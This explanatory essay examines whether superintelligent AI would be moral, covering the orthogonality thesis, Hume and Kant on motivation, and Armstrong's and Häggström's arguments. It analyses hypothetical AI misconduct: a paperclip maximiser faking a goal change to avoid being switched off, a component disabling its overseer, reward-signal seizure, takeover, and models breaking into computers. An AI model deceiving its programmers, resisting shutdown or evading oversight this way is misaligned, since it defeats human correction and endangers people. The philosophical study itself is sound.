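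Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. An infant who trusted nobody until they had proved reliable would never find out whom to trust, so infants begin by trusting people and become more selective with experience. To predict other people, they have to learn what those people want and believe. They need the same knowledge to treat people well. In their second year, children will help a stranger struggling with a task, without any reward. By three or four, they will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. He argues that this readiness to cooperate is a large part of human intelligence. At two, children are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but much better at working together.

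Railton also points to informal polls of his students. About 80% say that one should divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, but about 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Most say they would trust a roommate no more or less for diverting the trolley, but 70% to 80% say they would trust one less for pushing the man. Railton thinks this suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. If he is right, moral judgement uses some of the same abilities as predicting behaviour.

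A planner that had these abilities might use them only to predict. A swindler also needs to know whom people trust and what would hurt them. Railton replies that psychopaths tend to be impulsive and bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. He accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but says they exploit cooperative communities and couldn't build one themselves. This is a good point about humans, who need strangers to cooperate with them, but a superintelligence might be able to cooperate with thousands of copies of itself and have no need to be fair to anyone else.

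Railton does not claim that a superintelligence must be ethical. He states the shared root as a hypothesis, and at most it could show that machines that learn as children do are likely to become ethical as they become intelligent. He closes by arguing that a superintelligence should see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if they have let it "grow up socially". That gives the machine a reason to keep people alive, but only while they are useful to it. According to Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton is more concerned with the partly intelligent systems people already use than with superintelligence.

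Machines may also learn too differently from children for the comparison to hold. Dung points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can make a system very good at collecting almost any reward. Some programs that play video games, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because it scores points. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. If it couldn't, intelligence would put some limits on goals, though not necessarily moral ones.

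*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a stronger position, calling evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story separates intelligence from values. But a fox's intelligence also developed to serve its needs, which include eating rabbits. Even if every intelligent mind must value something, the planner could value its own survival and electricity supply, and questioning those values might never lead it to care about the village.

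## Would moral knowledge motivate a superintelligence?

The planner might question its goal, correctly conclude that electricity is not worth three hundred lives, and open the gates anyway. People often act against their moral beliefs in smaller ways. A man with a free afternoon may know he ought to visit a lonely aunt and still stay at home, though he will usually feel some pull towards going. Philosophers disagree about where this pull comes from, and therefore about whether a superintelligence would feel it.

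### Hume and Kant on what moves people

Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. *Moral Motivation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives the example of someone who believes an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. This belief won't make them take the antibiotic unless they also think they have the infection and want to be cured, or think they ought to treat it. Hume thought even beliefs about right and wrong can't motivate without a desire. If he was right, the planner could believe that the flood was wrong but have no motivation to prevent it, unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. Greater intelligence would give it more true beliefs, but those beliefs wouldn't give it that desire.

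Hume's followers have to explain why people's motives follow their moral beliefs so closely. Suppose a woman is hurrying to keep a promise when she passes a stranger in trouble. If she decides that helping the stranger matters more than keeping the promise, she becomes inclined to stop. Hume's followers can explain this change by saying that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. But a machine would have this desire only if its design or training had produced it.

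Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements are requirements of reason and so apply to every rational being. On his view, an agent that recognises its duty can act on it without any earlier desire to do so, and is not fully rational if it ignores it. Suppose the planner's policy is to destroy anyone who threatens its electricity supply. It couldn't want every powerful agent to follow this policy, because another machine might then destroy the planner to get the river. Kant would say that the planner is making an exception of itself, and that a fully rational agent would not. A follower of Hume can answer that the planner can follow the policy without wanting others to, and that doing so gets it more electricity without making its reasoning about dams any worse.

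Many recent philosophers reject Hume's view without accepting all of Kant's. Some think a moral belief can move people directly, and others think it produces a desire that then moves them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such views imply that people who are not moved by what they believe to be right have failed in some way at thinking. If these views are right, a superintelligence would be less likely to be indifferent to what it believes is right, because it is supposed to fail at thinking less often than humans do. The entry suggests, however, that Hume's view is still dominant.

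### The Moral Realism Tall Order

The argument that a superintelligence must be moral has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three premises are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would learn that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, and would stop. He accepts that this would defeat most of his own case for the orthogonality thesis, but he is sceptical of the combination. He points out how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would both allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that anything intelligent enough worked for the good.

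People who accept the second premise often compare ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a number, but a machine would need to know a lot of mathematics to turn the Earth into paperclips. If it can discover mathematical facts by reasoning, perhaps it can discover moral facts the same way. Humans may be a precedent. Evolution shaped their minds for survival and reproduction, yet they used them to work out that slavery was wrong.

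The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A mind with false mathematical beliefs will probably contradict itself eventually, or design a bridge that falls down, but a mind with false moral beliefs may never have either problem, because monstrous values can be consistent. If reasoning mostly works by removing inconsistencies, a mind's final moral views could depend on the ones it started with.

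Dung mentions some historical evidence for a link between intelligence and moral insight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. But the Nazis had driven many of these scientists out of their jobs for being Jewish, so they did not need unusual insight to oppose the regime. As humans, they also presumably cared about other people already.

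The third premise is the most demanding. Moral internalism, as Lu defines it, requires only "at least a minimal motivation" to do what one judges right, but the argument needs a motivation strong enough to override every other motive. Plato believed something like this, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him. In Plato's ideal city, philosopher-kings have unchecked power, and their knowledge of the good ensures that they will pursue it whatever else they might want. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate anyone who knew of them this strongly, and concluded that no such values exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces an overriding motive to do it, so hardly any of them would accept the third premise in the form the argument needs.

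A weaker motive could still save the village, but weak moral motives protect people only when doing the right thing requires giving up little. The dam in the valley would yield 100 units of power and the one upstream 90. If knowing that the flood is wrong affects the planner's decision as much as a loss of 5 units would, the valley dam scores 95 and the planner builds it. If the knowledge counts as much as a loss of 15 units, the valley dam scores 85 and the planner builds upstream. But if the upstream dam yielded only 60 units, the planner would flood the village in both cases.

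*Against Coercion* (2026) defends a version of the argument, holding that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Yet the paper also holds that we can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that this is why people can deserve praise or blame. If genuine moral agents can break moral laws, a machine could be one and still do wrong. The conclusion would follow if "genuine moral agent" meant an agent that does what is right, but then someone would have to show that a superintelligence would be such an agent.

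### How many philosophers accept the premises?

In 2020, the online philosophy index PhilPapers surveyed the views of professional philosophers. Dung reports the answers of specialists in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths | Realism: 65.35% | Anti-realism: 25.88% | 11.40% |
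| Moral motivation | Internalism: 41.18% | Externalism: 44.80% | 16.74% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one view. In PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41.0% of all the philosophers who answered the question favored internalism and 39.3% favored externalism.

The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% of them (41.18% of 65.35%) would accept both. Dung warns that realists seem more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Given the percentages in the table, it could be as low as about 7%.

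Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire helps explain why it is hard to hold both that there are independent moral truths and that moral judgements always motivate. Realists usually think that a moral judgement is a belief about a fact. If Hume is right, such a belief isn't guaranteed to motivate. Some anti-realists can explain moral motivation simply, because they think moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes, so anyone who sincerely makes one already has the motive. But then there is no independent moral truth for a superintelligence to discover. Someone who wants to keep both claims has to explain how knowing a fact could motivate every mind.

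### Dung's two replies

Dung's first reply is that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best in the world at ethics and not care about it. If it wanted only paperclips, it would judge whether to adopt a moral goal by how many paperclips that would produce, and would normally keep its existing goal.

This is a good answer to the idea that a machine skilled at ethics would therefore be good. But it relies on a view close to Hume's, that nothing can motivate a superintelligence unless it serves a goal the machine already has. Kantians and many internalists deny this. Dung has a second reply for internalists, in which he grants a strong form of their view for the sake of argument.

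Strong internalism holds that the link between sincere moral judgement and motivation has no exceptions. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements will cause. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry and stop being a bachelor. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

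Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This view leaves even more room for an indifferent machine, because a superintelligence might not meet the condition. Many internalists also accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one.

The second reply moves the doubt from the third premise of the Tall Order to the second. If nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it, then a machine without such motivation can't know that anything is wrong. In that case, we can't assume that intelligence would bring this knowledge, because a machine that had read every book on ethics might know only which acts people call wrong.

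An internalist could answer that the link between moral knowledge and motivation is more than a matter of words. Water necessarily contains hydrogen, and that is a fact about water as well as about how we use the word. Similarly, there might be a real state of grasping that something is wrong, which no mind could be in without being motivated. But the internalist would still have to show that a superintelligence must be in this state, rather than a similar one that let it say all the same things and left it indifferent.

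### Amoralists and psychopaths

An amoralist is someone who seems to make ordinary moral judgements but is unmoved by them. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who understands the subject extremely well, gives good advice, and feels no inclination to follow it. Externalists think such a person could exist and make genuine moral judgements. Internalists usually agree that such a person could exist but deny that the judgements would be genuine. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean only what others say one ought to do.

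Internalism has some support in everyday life, though this may look like a convenient way to avoid a counterexample. Bromwich (2013) observes that we tend to test whether people really judge an act to be right by whether they are motivated to do it. If a man with plenty of money said that he was morally obliged to repay a loan but felt no inclination to repay it, his friends might well doubt that he meant it.

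Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists. Research leaves it unclear how well they understand morality. Children can usually distinguish acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them, such as talking in class, from acts that would be wrong without a rule, such as hitting someone. The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders were bad at this. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a different test, in which they told prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Overall, prisoners with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others did.

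The later result suggests that psychopaths may know more about morality than their behaviour implies. But it can't settle the dispute between internalists and externalists, because the prisoners could have sorted the acts by asking themselves what other people would say. Internalism also requires only a little moral motivation, and it is hard to show that anyone has none at all.

Psychopaths are a poor model for a paperclip maximiser in any case, because they generally care about their own pain and pleasure, even if they seem to care too little about other people's. They may show that a clever mind can be selfish, but not that it can want nothing except paperclips.

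### Does an indifferent machine lack understanding?

If strong internalists are right, a planner that is completely unmoved doesn't believe that the flood is wrong, and so doesn't know it. It therefore lacks moral understanding, however well it talks about ethics. The person at the inquiry who said that the planner did not understand what it was doing would be correct. It is less clear that the planner would also be less intelligent.

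*the domain of orthogonality*, an online essay about Bostrom's thesis, argues that a machine that did not understand morality would be worse at achieving many goals. Morals guide what people do, so the machine would be worse at predicting people, especially in new situations. A machine trying to turn everyone into paperclips would need to predict people very well, because they would try to stop it. If moral truths motivate everyone who understands them, the machine would come to care about people as it learned to predict them.

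The essay warns that this is motivated reasoning and mentions several ways it could fail. A machine might know moral truths only implicitly, in a way that doesn't motivate it. It might also be so powerful that it doesn't need to predict what people will do.

The argument's main weakness is the step from predicting people to comprehending moral truths. The planner has to know what the villagers think is wrong, but not whether they are correct, just as an atheist can predict the rulings of a religious court without sharing its faith.

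The step would be more plausible if people were very good at finding moral truths. The easiest way to predict a good mathematician's answer to a problem is often to solve the problem, and the easiest way to predict a wise person's verdict might be to work out what is right. But the planner could then treat its answer as information about what the wise person will say. If the answer didn't motivate the planner, a strong internalist would have to say that it had not made a moral judgement. In that case, the planner can predict the verdict without making a moral judgement, and its indifference doesn't make its predictions worse.

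Whether the machine is superintelligent therefore depends on the definition, though the harm to the villagers is the same either way. If superintelligence means outperforming humans, the missing judgement may not hurt the machine's performance, so it could still qualify. If superintelligence includes good intentions, as it does for Lu, the machine doesn't qualify. A Kantian could add that the machine is not fully rational.

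### Bostrom's three ways

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate on their own. He describes three ways this could happen, any one of which would be enough.

The machine might have other desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs produce. Critics reply that engineers train AI systems instead of writing desires into them, and that reflection can weaken even strong desires. For example, people have learned to overcome disgust when they could see no good reason for it. This shows that strong desires sometimes weaken, but people who overcome disgust usually have other desires that oppose it, such as a wish to be fair. A machine with a single, very strong desire would have only its moral beliefs to counteract it.

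A machine might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Dung's second reply leads to a similar conclusion, because it allows a machine to know all about ethics without making any moral judgements.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a superintelligence might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Such a system would have no moral beliefs to motivate it. This is the least convincing of the three suggestions, because a superintelligence has to predict the world very well, and whatever it uses to do so would seem to be a lot like beliefs, at least about ordinary facts.

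### Pain on a future Tuesday

Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a pleasure-seeker with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who doesn't care what he will feel on future Tuesdays, to show that someone could be intelligent without being fully rational. Parfit deliberately ruled out any factual mistake. The man knows that pain on a Tuesday will feel as bad as pain on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar people invented.

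Suppose a man gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays. He can have an operation on Tuesday that causes 50 units of pain, or one on Wednesday that causes 5. He forecasts the pain and does the arithmetic correctly, but he chooses Tuesday because he counts its pain as 0 and Wednesday's as 5.

*The domain of orthogonality* objects that the man could not be good at every goal. If he were trying to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would plan badly, because he would keep moving his pain to Tuesdays. This would be a fair criticism if his indifference distorted all his thinking, but he could still schedule operations for a hospital and book the other patients for Wednesday if that meant less pain for them. He can plan for less pain, but he doesn't want to do it for himself.

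People who reject the orthogonality thesis can use the same example against it. They think that a far more intelligent version of this man would see that the day of the week is no reason to ignore pain, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The fact that we can imagine a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips does not persuade them. We can also imagine a mind that refuses to believe in evolution but is brilliant at everything else, but we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution because it would reason well about everything.

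This is a good reply to anyone who relies on imagination alone. But someone who rejects evolution has a false belief that evidence from fossils and genes can correct, whereas Parfit's man has no false belief about the pain, the calendar or himself. More experience wouldn't obviously change his attitude either. Pearce holds that access to suffering brings concern about it, but this man has already suffered on many Tuesdays.

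The critics can say that he is still missing the fact that he has a reason to care about next Tuesday. They may be right, but a very intelligent mind might not discover this fact, or might discover it and not respond to it. We can be sure it would do both only if we count responding to reasons as part of intelligence, which Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves out.

### A moral superintelligence might still kill everyone

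Even if all three premises of the Tall Order were true, humans might not survive. Häggström cites a passage on hedonistic utilitarianism from Bostrom's 2014 book. On this view, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. If the view were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so the machine would take them apart and use the material.

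Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would agree to let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium but keep one small reserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could live for billions of years. Since about a hundred billion other galaxies would still be full of pleasure, the reserve would reduce total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion.

The compromise works only if people can decide what the machine values. If its values came from the moral truth instead, as the Tall Order implies, the machine would have no reason to give up even one galaxy. Häggström concludes that if hedonistic utilitarianism and the Tall Order are both true, building a superintelligence would doom us.

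Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon think this possibility goes against the spirit of calling extinction a risk. They may be right about the word "risk", but few people would call a superintelligence safe if it would kill them for a morally good reason.

Many moral theories other than hedonistic utilitarianism forbid killing some people to please others. If the villagers have a right not to be drowned for other people's benefit, a planner that always acted on the moral truth would build its dam upstream. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, the planner would flood the valley whenever the extra electricity brought other people enough pleasure to outweigh three hundred deaths.

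## What does each answer imply for the orthogonality thesis?

A planner that always acted on the moral truth would be a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis whether or not it spared the village, because its intelligence would have determined its goal. People use the thesis's name for at least three claims, and how much the counterexample would weaken the thesis depends on which claim is meant.

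### Three claims under one name

The possibility claim is that for more or less any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that designing such an agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Some goals are impossible, such as Arbital's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do even if aliens offered a fortune for it. But people could easily make paperclips for a fortune, so according to the strong form, a mind that simply wants paperclips needs no extra machinery and no blind spots. The independence claim is that, in practice, knowing how intelligent a machine is tells us almost nothing about its goals.

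The possibility claim and the strong form could both be true while the independence claim is false. Similarly, people can paint a house any colour, and purple paint is no harder to apply than white, but most houses are not purple.

Defending the possibility claim does not establish the independence claim, but it is easy to argue as if it did. For example, someone might say that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone because humans could survive under only a tiny fraction of possible goals. This would follow if somebody picked the machine's goal at random, but engineers train machines with particular goals in mind. They may fail, though that needs a separate argument. The name of the thesis adds to the confusion, since statisticians often call two variables orthogonal when they are uncorrelated.

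Defenders sometimes argue that there are so many possible minds that at least one is likely to be a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Arbital concedes that a critic could use the same argument to show that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind might exist, but it would need some odd arrangement to keep the mistake out of its engineering, and the critic can say that a mind that wants paperclips would need one too. The number of possible minds therefore gives some support to the possibility claim but very little to the strong form.

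### Armstrong's unlimited designer

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a restricted version of the possibility claim. He says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind is so complicated that it would cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. The second kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. It is hard to see how a machine with that goal could have become intelligent.

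Armstrong's argument for the remaining goals starts with machines that nobody could build. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can turn it into a reward, and AIXI, the ideal agent that might drop an anvil on itself, will pursue any reward. Armstrong then imagines a similar agent whose goal is to make paperclips and which has to design an AI that could run in our world. With unlimited time and computing power, it would find the best design. If that design would work, the AI is possible even though its designer is not.

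Anyone who disagrees has to say that for some goal this super-agent must fail, that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years on the project, and that no training or evolution could produce such an AI. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

The list is less damaging than it sounds because, as Armstrong acknowledges, the other failures all follow from the claim that no efficient agent with that goal can exist. Someone who already believes this will not be surprised that nobody can design such an agent. The argument also has a gap at the start. Arbital notes that AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can have goals only about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. A designer of this kind might build a machine that seizes control of the signal and makes no paperclips. If the designer wants the paperclips themselves, the argument assumes that a supremely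 intelligent agent can want them, which the critics deny.

Armstrong has a more practical suggestion for machines of about human ability. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar threat into one program, with a simple part that counts paperclips and a clever part that has the goal of avoiding being erased by the simple one. The whole program would then pursue paperclips. This seems possible, but it would be less reliable in a superintelligence, because the clever part would probably find a way to disable the simple one.

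### Can a goal depend on a mistake?

Suppose the planner's goal is to dam the valley while believing that nobody lives there, where the belief is part of the goal. To achieve it, the planner would have to avoid learning about three hundred people who may try to stop it. It could plan with full knowledge of the village and then erase the memory just before construction, but after that it would respond badly to anything the villagers did.

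This goal belongs among Armstrong's exclusions, such as the wish to be less efficient, because it limits how well the agent can predict the effects of its own actions. The limit might be small if the false belief concerned something that hardly affected anything else. Arbital makes a similar exception for goals that specify how an agent must think as well as what it must achieve.

A machine can have the goal of making paperclips without any false belief about steel, people or itself. Pinker's charge of stupidity would rule out this goal for a superintelligence only if the machine had to misunderstand something to keep wanting paperclips.

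A goal can also rest on a mistake that the agent can correct. Armstrong allows even for logically impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of logic using that same logic. An intelligent agent with this goal would soon realise that it had to prove logic inconsistent, and could start trying to do so. Similarly, a planner built to please a river god could become very intelligent. It would then discover that there was no god to please, and we can't tell from the orthogonality thesis what it would want next.

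### A machine that only answers questions

Armstrong also argues from the ability to predict consequences. His "Oracle" is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a decision would lead to. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a planner that is about as clever as a person and whose only goal is to get electricity. The planner describes several dams, the Oracle predicts how much power each would produce and what the villagers would do, and the planner picks the best. Together, they behave like a superintelligence with the planner's goal.

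Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, so people who reject the orthogonality thesis have to explain why this skill would work for some goals and not for others.

A planner of ordinary ability might think only of mediocre plans for the Oracle to rank. But the planner could also ask the Oracle to predict what a brilliant engineer would propose if someone paid them for every unit of power.

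The Oracle might also refuse to answer, or lie. If predicting this well required understanding morality, and understanding morality always motivated moral action, the Oracle would realise what the planner was doing and try to save the village. To defeat Armstrong's argument this way, a critic has to show that anything that predicts well will also be morally motivated. The world model that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices gives no reason to expect this, since it contains only probabilities.

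### What the four kinds of understanding imply

The table shows how each answer about what superintelligence requires affects the thesis. "Stands" means the answer gives no reason to reject the claim. An "optimiser" is a machine that is superhuman at prediction and planning but lacks the kind of understanding listed in that row.

| If superintelligence requires | Possibility claim | Strong form | Independence claim |
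|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting effects on the world | Stands | Stands | Unsettled |
| Predicting effects on itself | Stands, except for goals that need self-deception | Stands if protecting a goal costs little | Weaker, since some agents gain by changing their goals |
| Moral understanding that need not motivate | Stands | Stands | Unsettled |
| Moral understanding that overrides all other motives | Fails for superintelligence, stands for optimisers | Fails for superintelligence, stands for optimisers | Fails for superintelligence, unsettled for optimisers |
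| Experiential understanding that need not motivate | Stands | Stands | Unsettled |
| Experiential understanding that overrides all other motives | Fails for goals that cause needless suffering, stands for optimisers | Fails for goals that cause needless suffering, stands for optimisers | Fails for superintelligence, unsettled for optimisers |

The orthogonality thesis presupposes that a superintelligence can predict the consequences of its actions, so requiring this kind of understanding is not an objection to the thesis. Foreseeing harm does not always bring an overriding desire to prevent it, since swindlers foresee their victims' losses and defraud them anyway. If it did, the possibility claim would fail for optimisers too, because they all have to predict.

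A machine that predicts effects on itself will look after its hardware and power supply, whatever its final goal. It will also foresee how people and other machines will react to that goal. This can give it a reason to change the goal, so the table marks the independence claim as weaker.

If moral understanding need not motivate, a superintelligence could understand ethics better than anyone else and still flood the village. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would also hold, because every superintelligence would have to learn ethics whatever its goal, so a goal of making paperclips would add no difficulty.

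If moral knowledge always overrides other motives, no superintelligence that has it can keep an immoral goal. The orthogonality thesis would then be false for superintelligence defined as including moral knowledge, but this would not constrain the goals of an optimiser that never acquired that knowledge.

The last two rows follow the same pattern. If a superintelligence must know what drowning is like, its designers have to build something that can feel, whether its goal is to make paperclips or run hospitals. If Pearce is right that access to suffering brings concern about it, no superintelligence with this access would cause suffering needlessly, but an optimiser that felt nothing still could.

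### Where a new definition would move the danger

Including overriding moral knowledge in the definition of superintelligence would not remove the danger but move it to optimisers, which would fall outside the definition. The new definition would matter if the missing insight kept them weak, and in a competition they would have to be very weak. In the discussion on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests a simple model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two in either direction. If one project is usually $r$ times as productive as the other, its chance of winning is

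$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. Christiano was estimating what an AI with good values would lose by being slightly inefficient, and found that a 5% disadvantage leaves a 48% chance of winning. The arithmetic is the same for an optimiser without moral understanding. If it were half as productive as its rival, it would win 24% of the time, and its chance would fall to about 1% only if it were a tenth as productive.

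A handicap that large seems unlikely if the optimiser can predict moral judgements without sharing them. It would be more likely if power depended on trust that a machine couldn't fake, or if skill at planning never extended beyond narrow problems such as Go. In either case, people who define superintelligence broadly would be right to worry less.

### Agents that gain by changing their goals

A machine normally protects its final goal, because changing it would mean achieving less of its current goal. Häggström gives an exception. A more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser, reads its goal directly from its code, and orders it to adopt the same goal as the kidnapper. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying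 leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

(Some theories of rational choice advise an agent to refuse, so that nobody has a reason to blackmail agents like it. Häggström says his example seems to fail for an agent that follows one of these.)

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that less dramatic cases could be common. These cases usually require that the agent cares how others will treat it, that those others can at least partly see its goal, and that the agent expects changing its goal to serve the goal it has now.

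Suppose a young paperclip maximiser could make 10²⁰ paperclips if its programmers left it alone, but there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off, so it expects to make 10¹⁹. It could promise to look after them, but they know that, given its goal, it would break the promise as soon as it safely could. It therefore considers rewriting itself to care equally about paperclips and about what the programmers want. This would halve its output but raise its chance of survival to 95%, so it would expect to make 4.75 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, which is better by its present goal.

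The machine would do even better if it could fake the change. In this example, it would prefer faking if its chance of fooling the programmers were above 47.5%. Miller and colleagues recognise this and add that a machine might secretly arrange for its old goal to return later. Humans would benefit from such bargains only if they could check a machine's goals very reliably.

The effect also depends on how much competition the machine faces. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to bargain, and Miller and colleagues accept that the thesis fully applies to it. At the other extreme, they imagine many equally advanced machines fighting over scarce resources, where any that falls slightly behind dies. Each would gain an advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more trusted ally or a more frightening enemy. If they could not agree to stop, the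 survivors might all end up with almost the same goal.

None of this refutes the possibility claim, because the machine in Häggström's story was a superintelligent paperclip maximiser until its kidnapper threatened it. Miller and colleagues say their examples count only against a version of the thesis on which any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. Such changes of goal also need not make a machine more moral, since a kidnapper that wanted thumbtacks could have used the same threat to make it pursue them.

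### A limited number of stable goals

A machine that keeps revising its goal might eventually settle on one. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures this as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path can end almost anywhere. If moral truths exist and motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind, it always ends at the same point. There might also be a limited number of end points, as when rain falling on hills collects in a few lakes. Engineers would then have to find out which end points were good and give the machine a starting goal that leads to one of them.

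In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor defends a view between the extremes. Taylor thinks minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and goals, which stay the same. A mind has to express its goal in concepts, and learning changes its concepts. The planner that wanted to please a river god is a simple example. Taylor suggests that paperclips, too, seem most relevant to a mind of roughly human intelligence and would fit less naturally into a far more intelligent mind's concepts.

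This is a good reason to expect some change, but the change may be small. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still put plates on it. A superintelligence would still need rough concepts of villagers and paperclips to predict what happens in villages and factories, and it could keep using those concepts in its goals. The pressure to change would be greater in borderline cases, where its old concept of a paperclip didn't settle whether something counted as one.

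Taylor also points out that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Suppose one planner thinks there is a 10% chance that 300 people live in the valley and counts each death as a loss of 1 unit. Another thinks the chance is 20% and counts each death as half a unit. Both expect to lose 30 units by flooding the valley, so they make the same choice. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too, but considers this one of the weaker arguments. It does seem weak, because the planners' expected losses diverge once they learn more. If both see chimney smoke and become certain that the 300 people live there, one expects to lose 300 units and the other 150.

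Armstrong doubts that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. For that to happen, every designer who saw it coming would have to fail to prevent it despite doing everything they could, including designers with terrible goals. He also asks why failed attempts to give a machine a goal would lead to a few goals rather than a wider variety than anyone intended.

If only a few goals are stable, good ones may not be among them. Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that powerful machines can stably hold only certain goals, perhaps those about their own sensory input, because these are easier to check during training. He thinks most plausible failures of the orthogonality thesis would be bad news. The thesis allows a superintelligence to be kind as well as cruel, so its failure would be reassuring only if it ruled out cruel goals rather than kind ones.

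### What training produces

Dung argues that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that a machine can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Reinforcement learning works with almost any reward, which suggests that machines can learn those abilities without those goals. A system rewarded only for turning a whole galaxy into paperclips would never receive the reward, so it would learn nothing. But many other pointless goals can be rewarded often enough for a system to learn.

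Dung treats the reward as roughly the same as the system's final goal, which may be a mistake. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet people use contraception. If engineers reward a planner for producing electricity, its final goal might become something that went along with electricity during training, such as a full reservoir. Engineers would then have less control over the goal than Dung's argument suggests, although the goal would be no more likely to include protecting the village. Dung also accepts that the argument may not cover systems trained by other methods.

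Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values and knowledge together from the text they learn to predict. A model that continues the phrase "killing innocent people is" will probably produce a word such as "wrong" or "evil". Heylighen thinks that a model asked for a better paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh, except perhaps because its training text described Bostrom's thought experiment.

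This is a good description of how most models answer most requests, but human writing also includes murderers' confessions and plans for massacres. A model that predicts these well has learned what murderers want as well as what their victims want. The Claude models that broke into strangers' computers had also learned from human writing. A model's knowledge and values come from the same text, but that text contains many different values, and later training affects which of them the model acts on.

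Heylighen also argues that a machine with a single goal could not be very intelligent, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Animals avoid this problem because their many instincts and preferences rule out most options before the animal thinks about them. A machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have no such filter. It could never list every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, let alone remove them all.

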